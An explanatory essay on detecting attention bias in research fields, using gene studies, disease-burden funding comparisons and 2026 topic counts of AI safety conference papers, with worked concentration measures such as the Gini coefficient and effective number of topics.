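# How to Detect Attention Bias in a Research Field, and Whether the Methods Work for AI Alignment Research

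## What is attention bias, and what would show that a field has it?

Attention bias in a research field is a gap between the attention its topics receive and the attention their importance and tractability would justify. Biologists have long suspected their own field of it. *Human genes* (Dunham, 2018) recounts how one group after another has found since the early 2000s that a few fashionable genes, including TP53, dominate the literature year after year, although the human genome has around 20,000 protein-coding genes.

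One explanation for a pattern like this is the streetlight effect, which is named after a joke. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the earliest version O'Toole could find, which ran in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square, looking for a two-dollar bill. The man lost it on Atlantic Avenue, but he is looking in Copley Square because "the light's better up here." In later versions, the man is usually a drunk under a street lamp, and he has lost a wallet or a set of keys.

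Writers use the term "streetlight effect" loosely. Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* applies the term to almost any case of measuring what is convenient instead of what matters. In the 1980s, for instance, cardiologists gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, which is easy to record, and realised only in the early 1990s that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year. For comparing whole topics, it is more useful to define the streetlight effect more narrowly, as attention bias caused by ease of study.

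Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some critics say that it, too, concentrates on the problems that are easiest to study. Funders and researchers want to know whether these critics are right, because a problem that almost nobody studies could turn out to be the one that matters most as AI systems grow more powerful.

### The terms

Attention is the research effort a topic receives, measured in papers, money or researchers' time. A field's research portfolio is the distribution of its attention across topics. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, apply the term to the activities that a funder or large research organisation supports, and recommend using it to compare an organisation's mission with its priorities in practice. They add that a portfolio generally results from research activity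 rather than from a strategy planned beforehand. A field's portfolio can therefore be lopsided without anyone having chosen it.

Concentration is how unevenly attention falls on the topics, whatever the reason. It is a fact about counts and carries no verdict.

An importance estimate puts a number on how much a topic matters. Ideally, it ignores how much people study the topic, since otherwise it would partly repeat the measure of attention it is meant to check. The number always depends on a judgement about what counts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, discussed this problem in a 1997 booklet that the National Academies' *Criteria for Priority Setting* examines. Funding based on the number of deaths would neglect mental illness and arthritis, which disable people for decades. Funding based on economic cost would give a great deal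 to Alzheimer's disease and little or nothing to sudden infant death syndrome. The National Academies' committee concluded that choosing a measure of need expresses values.

Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra effort on a topic would produce. According to the NIH booklet, "Not all problems are equally approachable, no matter their importance to public health," and more spending on a disease is a waste when there are no promising paths to follow or too few qualified people to fund.

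A topic can be easy to study without being tractable, though the two often go together. In the joke, Copley Square is easy to search, but searching it can't turn up the two-dollar bill because the bill isn't there. Likewise, a topic can yield a steady supply of clean, publishable results without any progress on the problem that motivated the work.

Marginal return is the benefit of the next unit of effort on a topic, not the topic's total importance. It depends on importance, tractability and how much other people have already done. Wolinetz and Rockey point out in *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities* that the NIH can get very different returns from investing the same sum in two areas. Someone deciding what to fund next year needs to know the marginal return, but most published audits measure something closer to total importance because that is what the data allow.

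### A hundred papers on three topics

Suppose a field has three topics, A, B and C, and a hundred papers, with 80 on A, 15 on B and 5 on C. That distribution is very uneven, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether it is biased.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that all three topics are equally tractable and that returns diminish so that the value of one more paper is the topic's importance divided by the number of papers it already has. We can then apply this formula to two sets of importance scores.

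| Topic | Papers | Importance, first case | Value of the next paper | Importance, second case | Value of the next paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 1 | 30 | 0.4 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 40 | 8 |

The paper counts are the same in both cases. In the first case, the split is right because the next paper is equally valuable in any area, so moving a researcher from A to C gains nothing. In the second case, the field has a serious bias because the next paper on C is about 21 times as valuable as the next paper on A.

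A third possibility is that the importance scores are still 30/30/40 but extra effort on C would achieve almost nothing yet, perhaps because the instruments do not exist. Five papers on C may then be about right, or even too many. But this would not justify the difference between A and B. B matters as much as A and has less than a fifth as many papers, so anyone defending the whole allocation would also have to show that effort on B is only about a fifth as productive as effort on A. Claims of intractability need separate evidence for each topic.

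The rule that attention should match importance assumes something about how the total value of the work on a topic grows with the number of papers. If value grew with the square root of that number, the best split for importance scores of 80/15/5 would be about 96 papers on A, three on B and less than one on C. Nobody knows the real curve for any field, so a modest gap between attention and importance is weak evidence of bias. An audit has stronger evidence when the gap is too large for any plausible curve to explain.

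Tractability also changes over time. Wolinetz and Rockey mention imaging tools that let researchers study questions about the brain that were out of reach a decade before, so a split of research effort that was right in one year can be wrong ten years later. Tractability also depends partly on past attention. The NIH booklet counts a shortage of qualified investigators as a reason to hold back money, but other topics have investigators because past money trained them. Intractability can be a valid reason for giving a topic less attention, but a topic may also look intractable only because it has been neglected.

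Does it make sense to speak of the attention a topic deserves when so much is unknown? In *The Neglected Heart of Science Policy*, Sarewitz and Pielke write that an optimal portfolio may be an incoherent idea, because recognising one would require full agreement on the goals and advance knowledge of which research would succeed and how people would use it, but that some portfolios are still clearly better than others. The opposing view, which they trace to Michael Polanyi's 1962 writing, is that scientists who freely pursue knowledge already form a self-regulating market, so outsiders who try to steer them only get in the way. Sarewitz and Pielke reply that governments constantly justify research budgets by the results they expect, and that people who make such promises should be willing to have them checked.

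The sceptics do have good anecdotes. As a graduate student, Dunham studied a family of immune-system genes that included C4, whose role seemed well established even then. Nearly thirty years later, another group showed that variation in C4 helps to cause schizophrenia. Anyone who had concluded from the volume of past work that little remained to be learned about C4 would have been wrong, and any estimate of marginal return is uncertain for the same reason.

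### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about a field's priorities tend to run three claims together.

1. Attention is uneven.
2. Attention departs from importance.
3. Ease of study is the cause.

A count is enough to show the first. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that the 16% of human genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature of 2015.

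The second needs an importance estimate from outside the literature under audit. Stoeger and colleagues used two: whether people tolerate damage to the gene badly, and whether the gene had turned up in genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants associated with a disease. Both come from surveys of the whole genome, so they depend less on a gene's fame than a reading of the literature would. By these measures, the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to be important, but they received 13 times the attention. So researchers do favour important genes, but well beyond what these measures would suggest. The size of the excess is harder to judge, because a ratio of likelihoods can't be compared directly with a ratio of effort, and the comparison leaves out tractability.

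Stoeger and colleagues also treat NIH funding as a proxy for importance, but this proxy is not independent of attention. Funding per gene and papers per gene had a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order), which is what one would expect if both measured the same attention.

The third claim is the hardest to establish, because many things besides ease of study can pull attention away from importance, including fashion, the prestige of a technique, commercial interest, a funder's habits and historical accident. Stoeger and colleagues could predict a gene's paper count fairly well from its physical, chemical and biological properties. Several of these, such as how much protein the gene yields, plausibly make it easier to study. But the most predictive properties also included sensitivity to mutation, which is close to one of the team's own marks of importance, so the prediction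 does not isolate the effect of ease. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a later study of genome-wide experiments, found that the shift towards familiar genes occurs when researchers summarise and write up their results. By then the experiment has already measured the obscure genes along with the famous ones, so the difficulty of measuring them cannot fully explain the shift.

A field can be biased without being concentrated. If the three invented topics had importance scores of 80, 15 and 5 but 33 papers each, the field would have almost no concentration and a large bias. A field can also be biased without a streetlight effect. Sarewitz and Pielke suggest this happens in medicine, where research on genetics and treatments often takes priority over research on environment and prevention. They attribute this to advanced technology, prestige, markets and ideology.

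### What an audit has to choose

Before counting anything an auditor makes four choices, and each can create a skew or hide one.

The first is the unit. Biologists have an agreed list of genes, but in most fields somebody has to draw up the list of topics, and how they divide the field affects whether any topic looks dominant. Splitting topic A of the invented field into four subtopics of 20 papers each would leave no dominant topic, even though no researcher has changed what they do.

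Detecting attention bias also requires a way to measure attention. In *The Relation between Research Priorities and Societal Demands*, Ciarli and Ràfols (2018) compared rice research with the need for it in 16 countries over 28 years. They counted papers because there were no reliable figures for funding by topic and country. They also checked American data on health and agriculture, where the number of papers rose linearly with funding, on average. This supports counting papers in those two fields, but it isn't evidence for doing so in a field where one paper costs a thousand times as much as another, or where much of the work is never published. Funding is no better a measure, even when the figures exist. The National Academies' committee reported that NIH tracked spending in about 250 categories but had standard definitions for only roughly 30 of them.

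The auditor also has to choose a corpus, the body of work to count. Rafols, Ciarli and Chavarro (2023), in *Under-reporting research relevant to local needs in the south*, warn that any picture of a field depends on the data and methods behind it. Their example is again rice research, where the databases under-report work relevant to local needs in poorer countries. An auditor who relied on those databases could conclude that a topic was neglected when the research existed but wasn't indexed. Leaving out a whole class of funder can cause a similar error. In the late 1990s drug and biotechnology companies together spent more on research than NIH did, mostly on developing products, so a gap in the NIH portfolio was not necessarily a gap in medical research as a whole.

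Last, auditors have to sort the work into topics, using either an existing classification or software that groups papers by the words they share. Ciarli and Ràfols used software and got six topics, ranging from plant protection to genomics. If the question is about importance, auditors also have to sort needs into categories that can be compared with the research topics. Ciarli and Ràfols identified needs from national accounts of how each country used its rice and from data on farmers' and consumers' needs, such as how many calories people got from rice. Genomics, by then the topic with the most papers, had the weakest relation to those needs. For obesity, *Improving fitness* (2017) used questions asked by members of the European Parliament and matched them to research topics by similarity of vocabulary. The study calls the questions only a partial indicator of what society needs, and a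 research topic with no matching question may still matter to policy.

### Four kinds of method

The methods that biomedicine and psychology have used on themselves fall into four families, and none identifies a cause on its own. Measures of concentration show how unevenly work is spread across topics. Comparisons with importance estimates test whether the work goes to the topics that matter. A sample-diversity audit counts which people, animals, models or settings a literature has studied, to check whether they resemble the population it draws conclusions about. A translation rate is the share of a defined set of findings that reaches a defined stage of practical use within a stated time.

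## How concentrated is the work?

Measuring concentration is easier than using the other methods, because an auditor needs only a list of topics and the number of papers on each. But several formulas combine these counts into a single number, and for the same papers, one formula's result can rise while another's falls.

### The measures

The Lorenz curve shows how papers are distributed across all the topics in a field. With the topics sorted from least to most studied, it plots the cumulative share of papers against the cumulative share of topics. In the invented field with 80, 15 and 5 papers, the bottom third of the topics has 5% of the papers, the bottom two-thirds have 20%, and all three have 100%. If every topic had the same number of papers, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more uneven the field, the further the curve falls below that diagonal.

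The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It also comes directly from the counts:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nN)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers on topic i, n is the number of topics and N is the total number of papers. The double sum counts each pair of topics twice. In the invented field, the gaps are 65, 75 and 10, so the sum is 2 × 150 = 300. Dividing by 2 × 3 × 100 gives 0.5. The highest possible value is (n − 1)/n, not 1, so the maximum is about 0.67 for three topics and 0.94 for 17.

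The top-k share is simpler. It is the papers on the k most studied topics divided by all papers:

Tₖ = (papers on the k largest topics) / N

For the invented field, T₁ is 80%. When a field has thousands of topics, a percentage of the list is more useful than a fixed k. For example, Stoeger and colleagues found that half the publications are about 5% of genes.

The sum of squared shares is also known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

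H = Σᵢ (xᵢ/N)²

H is the probability that two papers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, are on the same topic. For the invented field, H is 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025, or 0.665. The effective number of topics is 1/H, which is about 1.5 here. A field split equally among ten topics would have an H of 0.1 and an effective number of ten.

The Gini is calculated from the differences between every pair of topics, so a long tail of tiny topics raises it. Squaring makes small shares negligible, so H depends almost entirely on the few biggest topics.

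### Skew in the study of genes

Su and Hogenesch (2007), in *Power-law-like distributions in biomedical publications and research funding*, counted the papers linked to each of the 40,822 human genes then listed in Entrez Gene, a US government database. Of these genes, 16,346 had no papers, 6,325 had one and 3,959 had two, so about 65% had at most two. Only 64 had more than 200.

They fitted a power law to the distribution, in which the number of genes with k papers is proportional to k⁻ᵃ. The value of a was 1.31, so each doubling in the number of papers cuts the number of genes by a factor of about 2.5. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line accounted for 96% of the variation in their plot. They repeated the analysis on the grants that NIH funded in 2005, matching keywords to genes by hand because grants carry no gene names. The distribution was still skewed, but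 a was only 0.39 and the line accounted for just 56% of the variation.

The word "like" in their title is sensible, because on the fitted slope, genes with two papers should be about 40% as common as genes with one, and the actual figure is 63%. The blog post *Rah Power Laws* quotes a complaint by Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter in Science that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed statistical testing. Other distributions with long tails, such as the log-normal, can look much the same on a plot. The choice of curve hardly matters for an audit of attention, since the counts are very uneven whichever one fits best.

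The genes with no papers matter more. Su and Hogenesch left them out of the fit because zero has no logarithm, but they can't be left out of a Gini coefficient so easily. Forty per cent of the genes on the list have no papers, so a Gini coefficient for the whole list would be at least 0.40 even if all the other genes had equal attention. This minimum depends on what the database counts as a gene, and Entrez Gene had about twice as many entries as there are protein-coding genes.

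Su and Hogenesch, who wanted to "fight the power law", also sketched the distribution they would prefer, in which most genes have at least some papers and a few have many. Their example averages 100 papers per gene and has a Gini of about 0.38 (calculated here from the curve's parameters), so even they did not want papers spread almost evenly across genes. There is no agreed value above which a field is too concentrated.

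### Why equal topics end up with unequal shares

Su and Hogenesch attributed the skew to a tendency to study what is easy, and in particular what others have already studied. The tendency to study what others have studied can make a field lopsided on its own. According to Physics Today's *Citation statistics from 110 years of Physical Review*, Price noticed that well-cited papers keep attracting more citations than others, built on models by Yule and Simon to explain this pattern, and coined the term "cumulative advantage" for it.

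For example, suppose two equally important topics, A and B, have one paper each. Two newcomers then write one paper each, one after the other. Each picks a topic with probability proportional to the number of papers it already has, perhaps because more papers mean more data, tools and potential collaborators. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either topic. If she picks A, it has two of the three papers, so the second newcomer has a two-in-three chance of following her. A therefore gets both newcomers with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, B gets both with probability 1/3, and each topic gets one with probability 1/3.

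However many papers arrive, every possible division between A and B is equally likely, so a 90 to 10 split is as likely as a 50 to 50 split. Half the time, one topic ends up with at least three-quarters of the papers.

With 17 equal topics, the same rule gives an average Gini of (n − 1)/2n, or about 0.47, and the three luckiest topics take about 46% of the papers. These figures assume that all 17 topics start together. If a topic starts when its rivals already have a hundred papers each, it is only a hundredth as likely as each rival to get the next paper, so the skew is greater when topics start at different times. Simon's version, where a fixed fraction of new papers start new topics, produces a true power law. Its exponent is always above 2, so the simplest model does not reproduce the slope of 1.31 that Su and Hogenesch fitted.

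Nobody can rerun the history of genetics with a different gene attracting attention first, but *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of 1,000 agents saw the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the American Economic Review published in 2025 and listed the ones it would read in full. Half of the agents could also see how many earlier agents in their group had picked each article. The average Gini was 0.753 in the groups without this information and 0.844 in the groups with it. In a second experiment with 200 agents, Chupilkin added five fictitious selections to the starting counts of randomly chosen articles. Later agents picked those articles 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest.

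An arbitrary early lead can therefore attract a great deal of later attention, at least when language models compile a reading list and give up nothing by doing so. But agents that weren't shown each other's choices already produced a Gini of 0.753, because they had similar preferences. The ranking of articles also barely differed between the two conditions. Shared judgement and imitation both concentrate attention, and we can't tell from the final counts how much each contributed.

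### Two counts of AI safety papers

Two projects in 2026 produced topic counts large enough for these measures. Both cover AI safety papers, a wider class than alignment research.

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public database released in July 2026, starts from all 55,794 papers accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and a score for how central safety was to the paper. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Because of this growth, 91% of the papers in the pooled table date from 2024 or later.

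Silva (2026) counted AI safety papers by topic in *Whose Safety?*, as part of testing whether the field deals with harm to Black people. The corpus is 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: the tracker's three conferences, a fourth on AI in general (AAAI), three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. One DeepSeek model screened every title and abstract, with instructions to keep doubtful cases, and classed 3,172 papers as safety research. A second DeepSeek model reread those and dropped any for which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182 papers, each with one of 19 main topics.

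The tracker's makers published their rubric and the classifier's reasoning for every paper, so outsiders can check individual labels, but they gave no error rate with their results. Silva reran both stages on samples with a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4. Agreement between the two models can be measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.89 for keeping or dropping a paper at the first stage, but only 0.46 for judging whether safety was more than a side note. The models gave the same answer to that second question 85% of the time, but most papers pass that test, so two raters would often agree by chance.

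One author then judged the cases where the models disagreed. On the side-note question, the human label matched the original label in 29 of 34 cases. At the first stage it matched in only 12 of 30. The original label had wrongly kept the other 18 papers, though the second stage is meant to remove such papers. Nobody checked the cases where the models agreed, and both could have been wrong.

The most relevant check for concentration is whether the two models agreed on topics. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83, but this was measured on seven broad groups of topics, not the 19 separate ones. The agreement therefore doesn't support the distinction between red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which are in the same group.

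| Topic | Tracker: papers (share) | Ten-venue count: papers (share) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
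| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (1.9%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1.1%) | 21 (1.0%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
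| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such topic | 91 (4.2%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such topic | 13 (0.6%) |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check for themselves. Control means using safeguards that are meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. Agent foundations is mathematical theory about goal-directed systems in general.

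### Working out the concentration

Neither project calculated the measures defined above, so the figures that follow are arithmetic from the published counts.

In the tracker, interpretability has a share of 0.282, which squares to 0.080. The other squared shares are 0.039 for alignment training, 0.016 for adversarial robustness, 0.015 for red-teaming, 0.007 for safeguards, 0.005 for scalable oversight, and 0.002 for the remaining eleven topics combined. All 17 squared shares add up to 0.164, and dividing 1 by this total gives 6.1 effective topics, which means the work is about as concentrated as if it were split equally among six topics.

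For the Gini there is a shortcut that avoids comparing all the pairs. Sort the topics from smallest to largest, multiply each count by its position in the list and add up the results, which gives 33,767. Then:

G = (2 × 33,767) / (17 × 2,328) − 18/17 = 0.65

The three largest topics, interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness, have 1,412 papers between them, or 61% of the total. The distribution is more uneven than the rich-get-richer rule produces on average when 17 equal topics start together. But this isn't evidence that the leading topics matter more, because several of the small topics started late. The tracker's makers say that dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring grew from essentially nothing.

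Silva's table gives a Gini of 0.72, 4.9 effective topics and a top-three share of 72%. The ten-venue count is therefore more concentrated on every measure. Does this mean the wider literature is narrower than the three big machine learning conferences?

The difference between the two tables is probably not real, or at least not as large as it looks. They differ most over red-teaming and adversarial robustness, which are closely related topics. A paper that presents a new way to break a language model and then tests some defences could go under either heading. The tracker has 286 papers on red-teaming and 298 on adversarial robustness, while the ten-venue count has 422 and 127. Together, the two topics make up 25.1% of the tracker's papers and 25.2% of the ten-venue papers.

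Merging the two topics makes the combined topic the second largest in both tables, after interpretability. The top-three share rises from 61% to 73% in the tracker and from 72% to 78% in the ten-venue count, although the papers in each are unchanged. The gap between the two counts shrinks from twelve percentage points to about five, and most of the remaining gap comes from interpretability, which has a larger share in the ten-venue count than in the tracker.

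Differences in the years and venues covered could explain the remaining gap. Of the tracker's 2,328 papers, 999 are from 2026, which Silva excluded because some proceedings had not come out. If the newer topics have been growing, a count that stops in 2025 will miss some of that growth. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together make up 4.3% of the tracker and 1.3% of the ten-venue count. The seven extra venues could also have a different mix of topics. The two extra topics in the ten-venue scheme can't explain the gap, because removing them would raise its top-three share to 76%.

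The results also depend on what counts as safety research. Silva includes interpretability work whenever it yields general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models, but classifies robustness research on narrow vision systems as reliability. This may be why the two projects disagree about the field's early history. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the biggest topic from 2020 to 2022, while in the ten-venue count, interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of safety papers in 2020.

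The projects agree closely on the overall size of the field. Safety papers were 4.2% of accepted papers in 2024 by the tracker's count and 4.0% by Silva's. In 2025 they were 6.1% and 6.4%. This agreement deserves only limited weight, because the projects used similar methods and read many of the same papers. Both used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, and all 17 of the tracker's topics are among Silva's 19. If DeepSeek models tend to label any study of a network's internals as safety research, both counts will contain the same mistake.

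A broader definition of safety would mean measuring the concentration of a largely different set of papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 papers from twelve venues with hand-made keyword lists, then had a language model confirm the matches. Their definition of safety was broader and included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in the ten-venue corpus and compared the labels. In that corpus, only 27% were labelled safety, while 31% were labelled reliability, 32% general machine learning and the rest ethics.

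### When the topic scheme changes

Merging red-teaming with adversarial robustness is a small change. A larger one could use the seven groups into which Silva also sorts the 19 topics. For example, one group combines interpretability with monitoring, and another combines policy, forecasting and AI welfare. The tracker's topics can be grouped the same way.

| Counts and scheme | Gini | Effective topics | Top-three share |
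|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 17 topics | 0.65 | 6.1 | 61% |
| Tracker, red-teaming and robustness merged | 0.68 | 5.1 | 73% |
| Tracker, seven groups | 0.42 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Ten venues, 19 topics | 0.72 | 4.9 | 72% |
| Ten venues, red-teaming and robustness merged | 0.75 | 4.4 | 78% |
| Ten venues, seven groups | 0.46 | 4.1 | 79% |

With seven groups, the Gini drops sharply to 0.42, which suggests a more even field, but the top-three share rises to 79%, which suggests a less even one. The Gini falls because the grouping absorbs the tiny topics that kept it high, and the top-three share rises because the grouping also makes the biggest categories bigger. Someone could therefore use the same grouping to argue either that AI safety research is balanced or that it isn't, depending on which number they quote.

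Splitting topics lowers the top-three share. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post introducing another database, objected that adversarial robustness was too coarse a category and proposed dividing it by type of jailbreak. Interpretability is just as easy to divide. Splitting it into three topics of 219 papers each would raise the tracker's effective number of topics from six to nine and lower its top-three share to 45%.

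For the same reason, Ginis from different fields are hard to compare. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million computer science abstracts and measured how unevenly the keywords occurred. The Gini was about 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI safety's Gini of 0.65 was measured over topics rather than keywords, so it doesn't show that AI safety is twice as concentrated as computer science. Lu and colleagues can compare one year with another because they applied the same procedure throughout. They also varied the number of keywords per abstract and found the same break in 2017.

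These measures are also best used for comparisons over time in AI safety, but the early years have few papers. Silva reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 and describes it as having almost disappeared. Those percentages correspond to about six of 34 papers in 2020 and about eight of 1,282 in 2025, so the topic stayed roughly the same size while the field grew nearly fortyfold. Paper counts can't show whether that is neglect, because that depends on whether more agent foundations work would have been useful.

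### Topics that barely register

Both schemes contain only topics that somebody thought to list and that at least one paper addressed, so a problem with no papers will appear only if an auditor adds it by hand. The Gini therefore depends on how many unstudied topics the auditor thinks to add. Adding m empty topics to a list of n changes the Gini from G to 1 − (1 − G) × n/(n + m). Five empty topics would raise the tracker's Gini from 0.65 to 0.73, an increase as large as the difference between the two counts. The effective number and the top-three share would not change.

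Both tables also give each paper only one main topic, which can hide work on others. Silva's classifier could record a second topic, but the published counts use only the first. Suppose 100 of the 761 interpretability papers in the ten-venue count were also about detecting deception, and each counted as half a paper in each topic. Interpretability would fall from 761 to 711, while scheming and deception would rise from 14 to 64. The effective number of topics would rise only from 4.9 to 5.3. Counting the overlap can greatly increase a small topic's total without changing the summary figures much, so a low count for a small topic is weak evidence that few people are working on the problem.

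The tracker's makers warn that much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. They describe their database as a record of how safety fits into mainstream AI research, not of safety research as a whole. Silva also left out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new evaluation would often go. That may partly explain why the ten-venue count includes only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations.

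*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a broader search. Its author, a former quantitative trader, began with about 350 AI safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read those that seemed to be about safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, well above either conference count, but its coverage depends on the choice of starting papers, and blog posts are still under-represented. The author also suspects that most of the papers are not substantive. If so, a topic's paper count may be a poor measure of how much useful work it has received.

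A modest amount of missing work could change how neglected a small topic looks. Control has nine papers in the tracker. If another hundred existed as preprints and reports, adding them would lower the top-three share from 61% to 58%, raise the effective number from 6.1 to 6.6, and move control from thirteenth place to seventh. The field-wide measures are fairly robust to gaps in the corpus, but people usually want to claim that a particular small topic is neglected, and that claim is not robust.

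### Counting by author, purpose or staff

Counting topics across the whole field would hide differences between the groups that do the research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Companies contributed to 383 of the papers and universities to 795. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers divided the credit, so a company with two of four authors got half a paper. Corporate research had increasingly concentrated in two of the study's eight categories (model alignment, and testing and evaluation), while research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic.

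The companies stand out more when the measure is citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the universities. The better measure depends on whether attention means the work people do or the work others read.

No single institution dominates the tracker's papers. The research-training programme MATS led the most, with 48, or about 2% of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 but had at least one author on 107. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses older data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, put Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top, with Tsinghua the only non-American institution in the first ten. The concentration is much greater among philanthropic funders. In the tracker, 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, while ten acknowledge the next funder, the Long-Term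 Future Fund. A single funder's preferences could therefore affect many papers, although most papers have no link to any safety organisation or funder that the tracker follows. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such a link.

Research on the security of AI systems divides more simply, into attacks and defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 articles that systematise what is known about part of the field. There were 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Of 21 further surveys, 15 allowed a ratio to be calculated, and the average was 2.15 to 1. A few surveys with high ratios of attacks to defences pull that average up, and pooling the counts from all 21 gives about 1.6 to 1.

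Whether attack or defence papers are more common depends on the venue. At the main security conferences, attack papers outnumber defence papers by about two to one or more. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three conferences in the tracker, defence papers are slightly ahead. The most attack-heavy of the 16 articles are about particular kinds of attack, so the choice of articles partly determines the result. Zhang also cautions that recent papers are scarce in the data because it takes time for them to be cited in surveys, so the narrowing of the gap after 2022 may not be real.

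Staff numbers are the closest to a direct measure of effort, since one paper may take one person a month and another may take ten people a year. According to estimates in a September 2025 list of technical AI safety organisations, 70 organisations have about 645 full-time researchers and other staff. Adding up the list's entries puts around 19% of them at organisations classed under interpretability, about 15% at ones that specialise in evaluations and just under 2% at ones that specialise in control. Interpretability is prominent here too, but evaluation groups have a far larger share of the staff than dangerous-capability evaluations have of the conference papers, presumably in part because these groups publish much of their work as reports.

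The staff figures are rough. The list assigns each organisation to a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic go under interpretability. About a third of the staff fall under "miscellaneous", and one organisation appears twice. Commenters pointed out that a list of safety organisations leaves out university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to one. Including them would probably bring the balance closer to that of the conference papers, because universities produce many of those papers.

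## Does research on diseases follow the harm they do?

Paper counts can show that a field studies some topics more than others, but a claim of bias also needs an estimate of how much each topic matters. Medicine has the best-developed estimates of this kind. Epidemiologists use records of death and illness, not the amount of research, to estimate how much harm each disease does. Since the 1990s, researchers have compared those estimates with what funders spend and what scientists publish.

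### The disability-adjusted life year

The usual unit of harm is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. AIHW, the Australian government's health statistics agency, counts two ways of losing one: dying before the expected age, or living with the effects of illness or injury. A disease's burden is the sum of the two:

DALYs = years of life lost (YLL) + years lived with disability (YLD)

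Epidemiologists calculate YLL by adding up, for each death, the number of years a person of that age could still expect to live. They calculate YLD by multiplying the number of new cases by the average duration of the illness and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

Suppose a disease kills one person at 60, when life expectancy in the life table is another 25 years, and ten other people live with the disease for five years each at a disability weight of 0.2. YLL is 25, YLD is 10 × 5 × 0.2 = 10, and the burden is 35 DALYs. The weight is a judgement about how bad the illness is, and a weight of 0.4 would raise the burden to 45 DALYs.

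Counting disability changes which diseases look important. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) lists World Health Organization estimates for 29 conditions in North America in 2004. Ischaemic heart disease ranked first by deaths, with 531,000, while depression killed about 1,000 people. But depression ranked first by disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), with 4.6 million, almost all from disability. Heart disease accounted for 3.0 million DALYs, mostly from early death.

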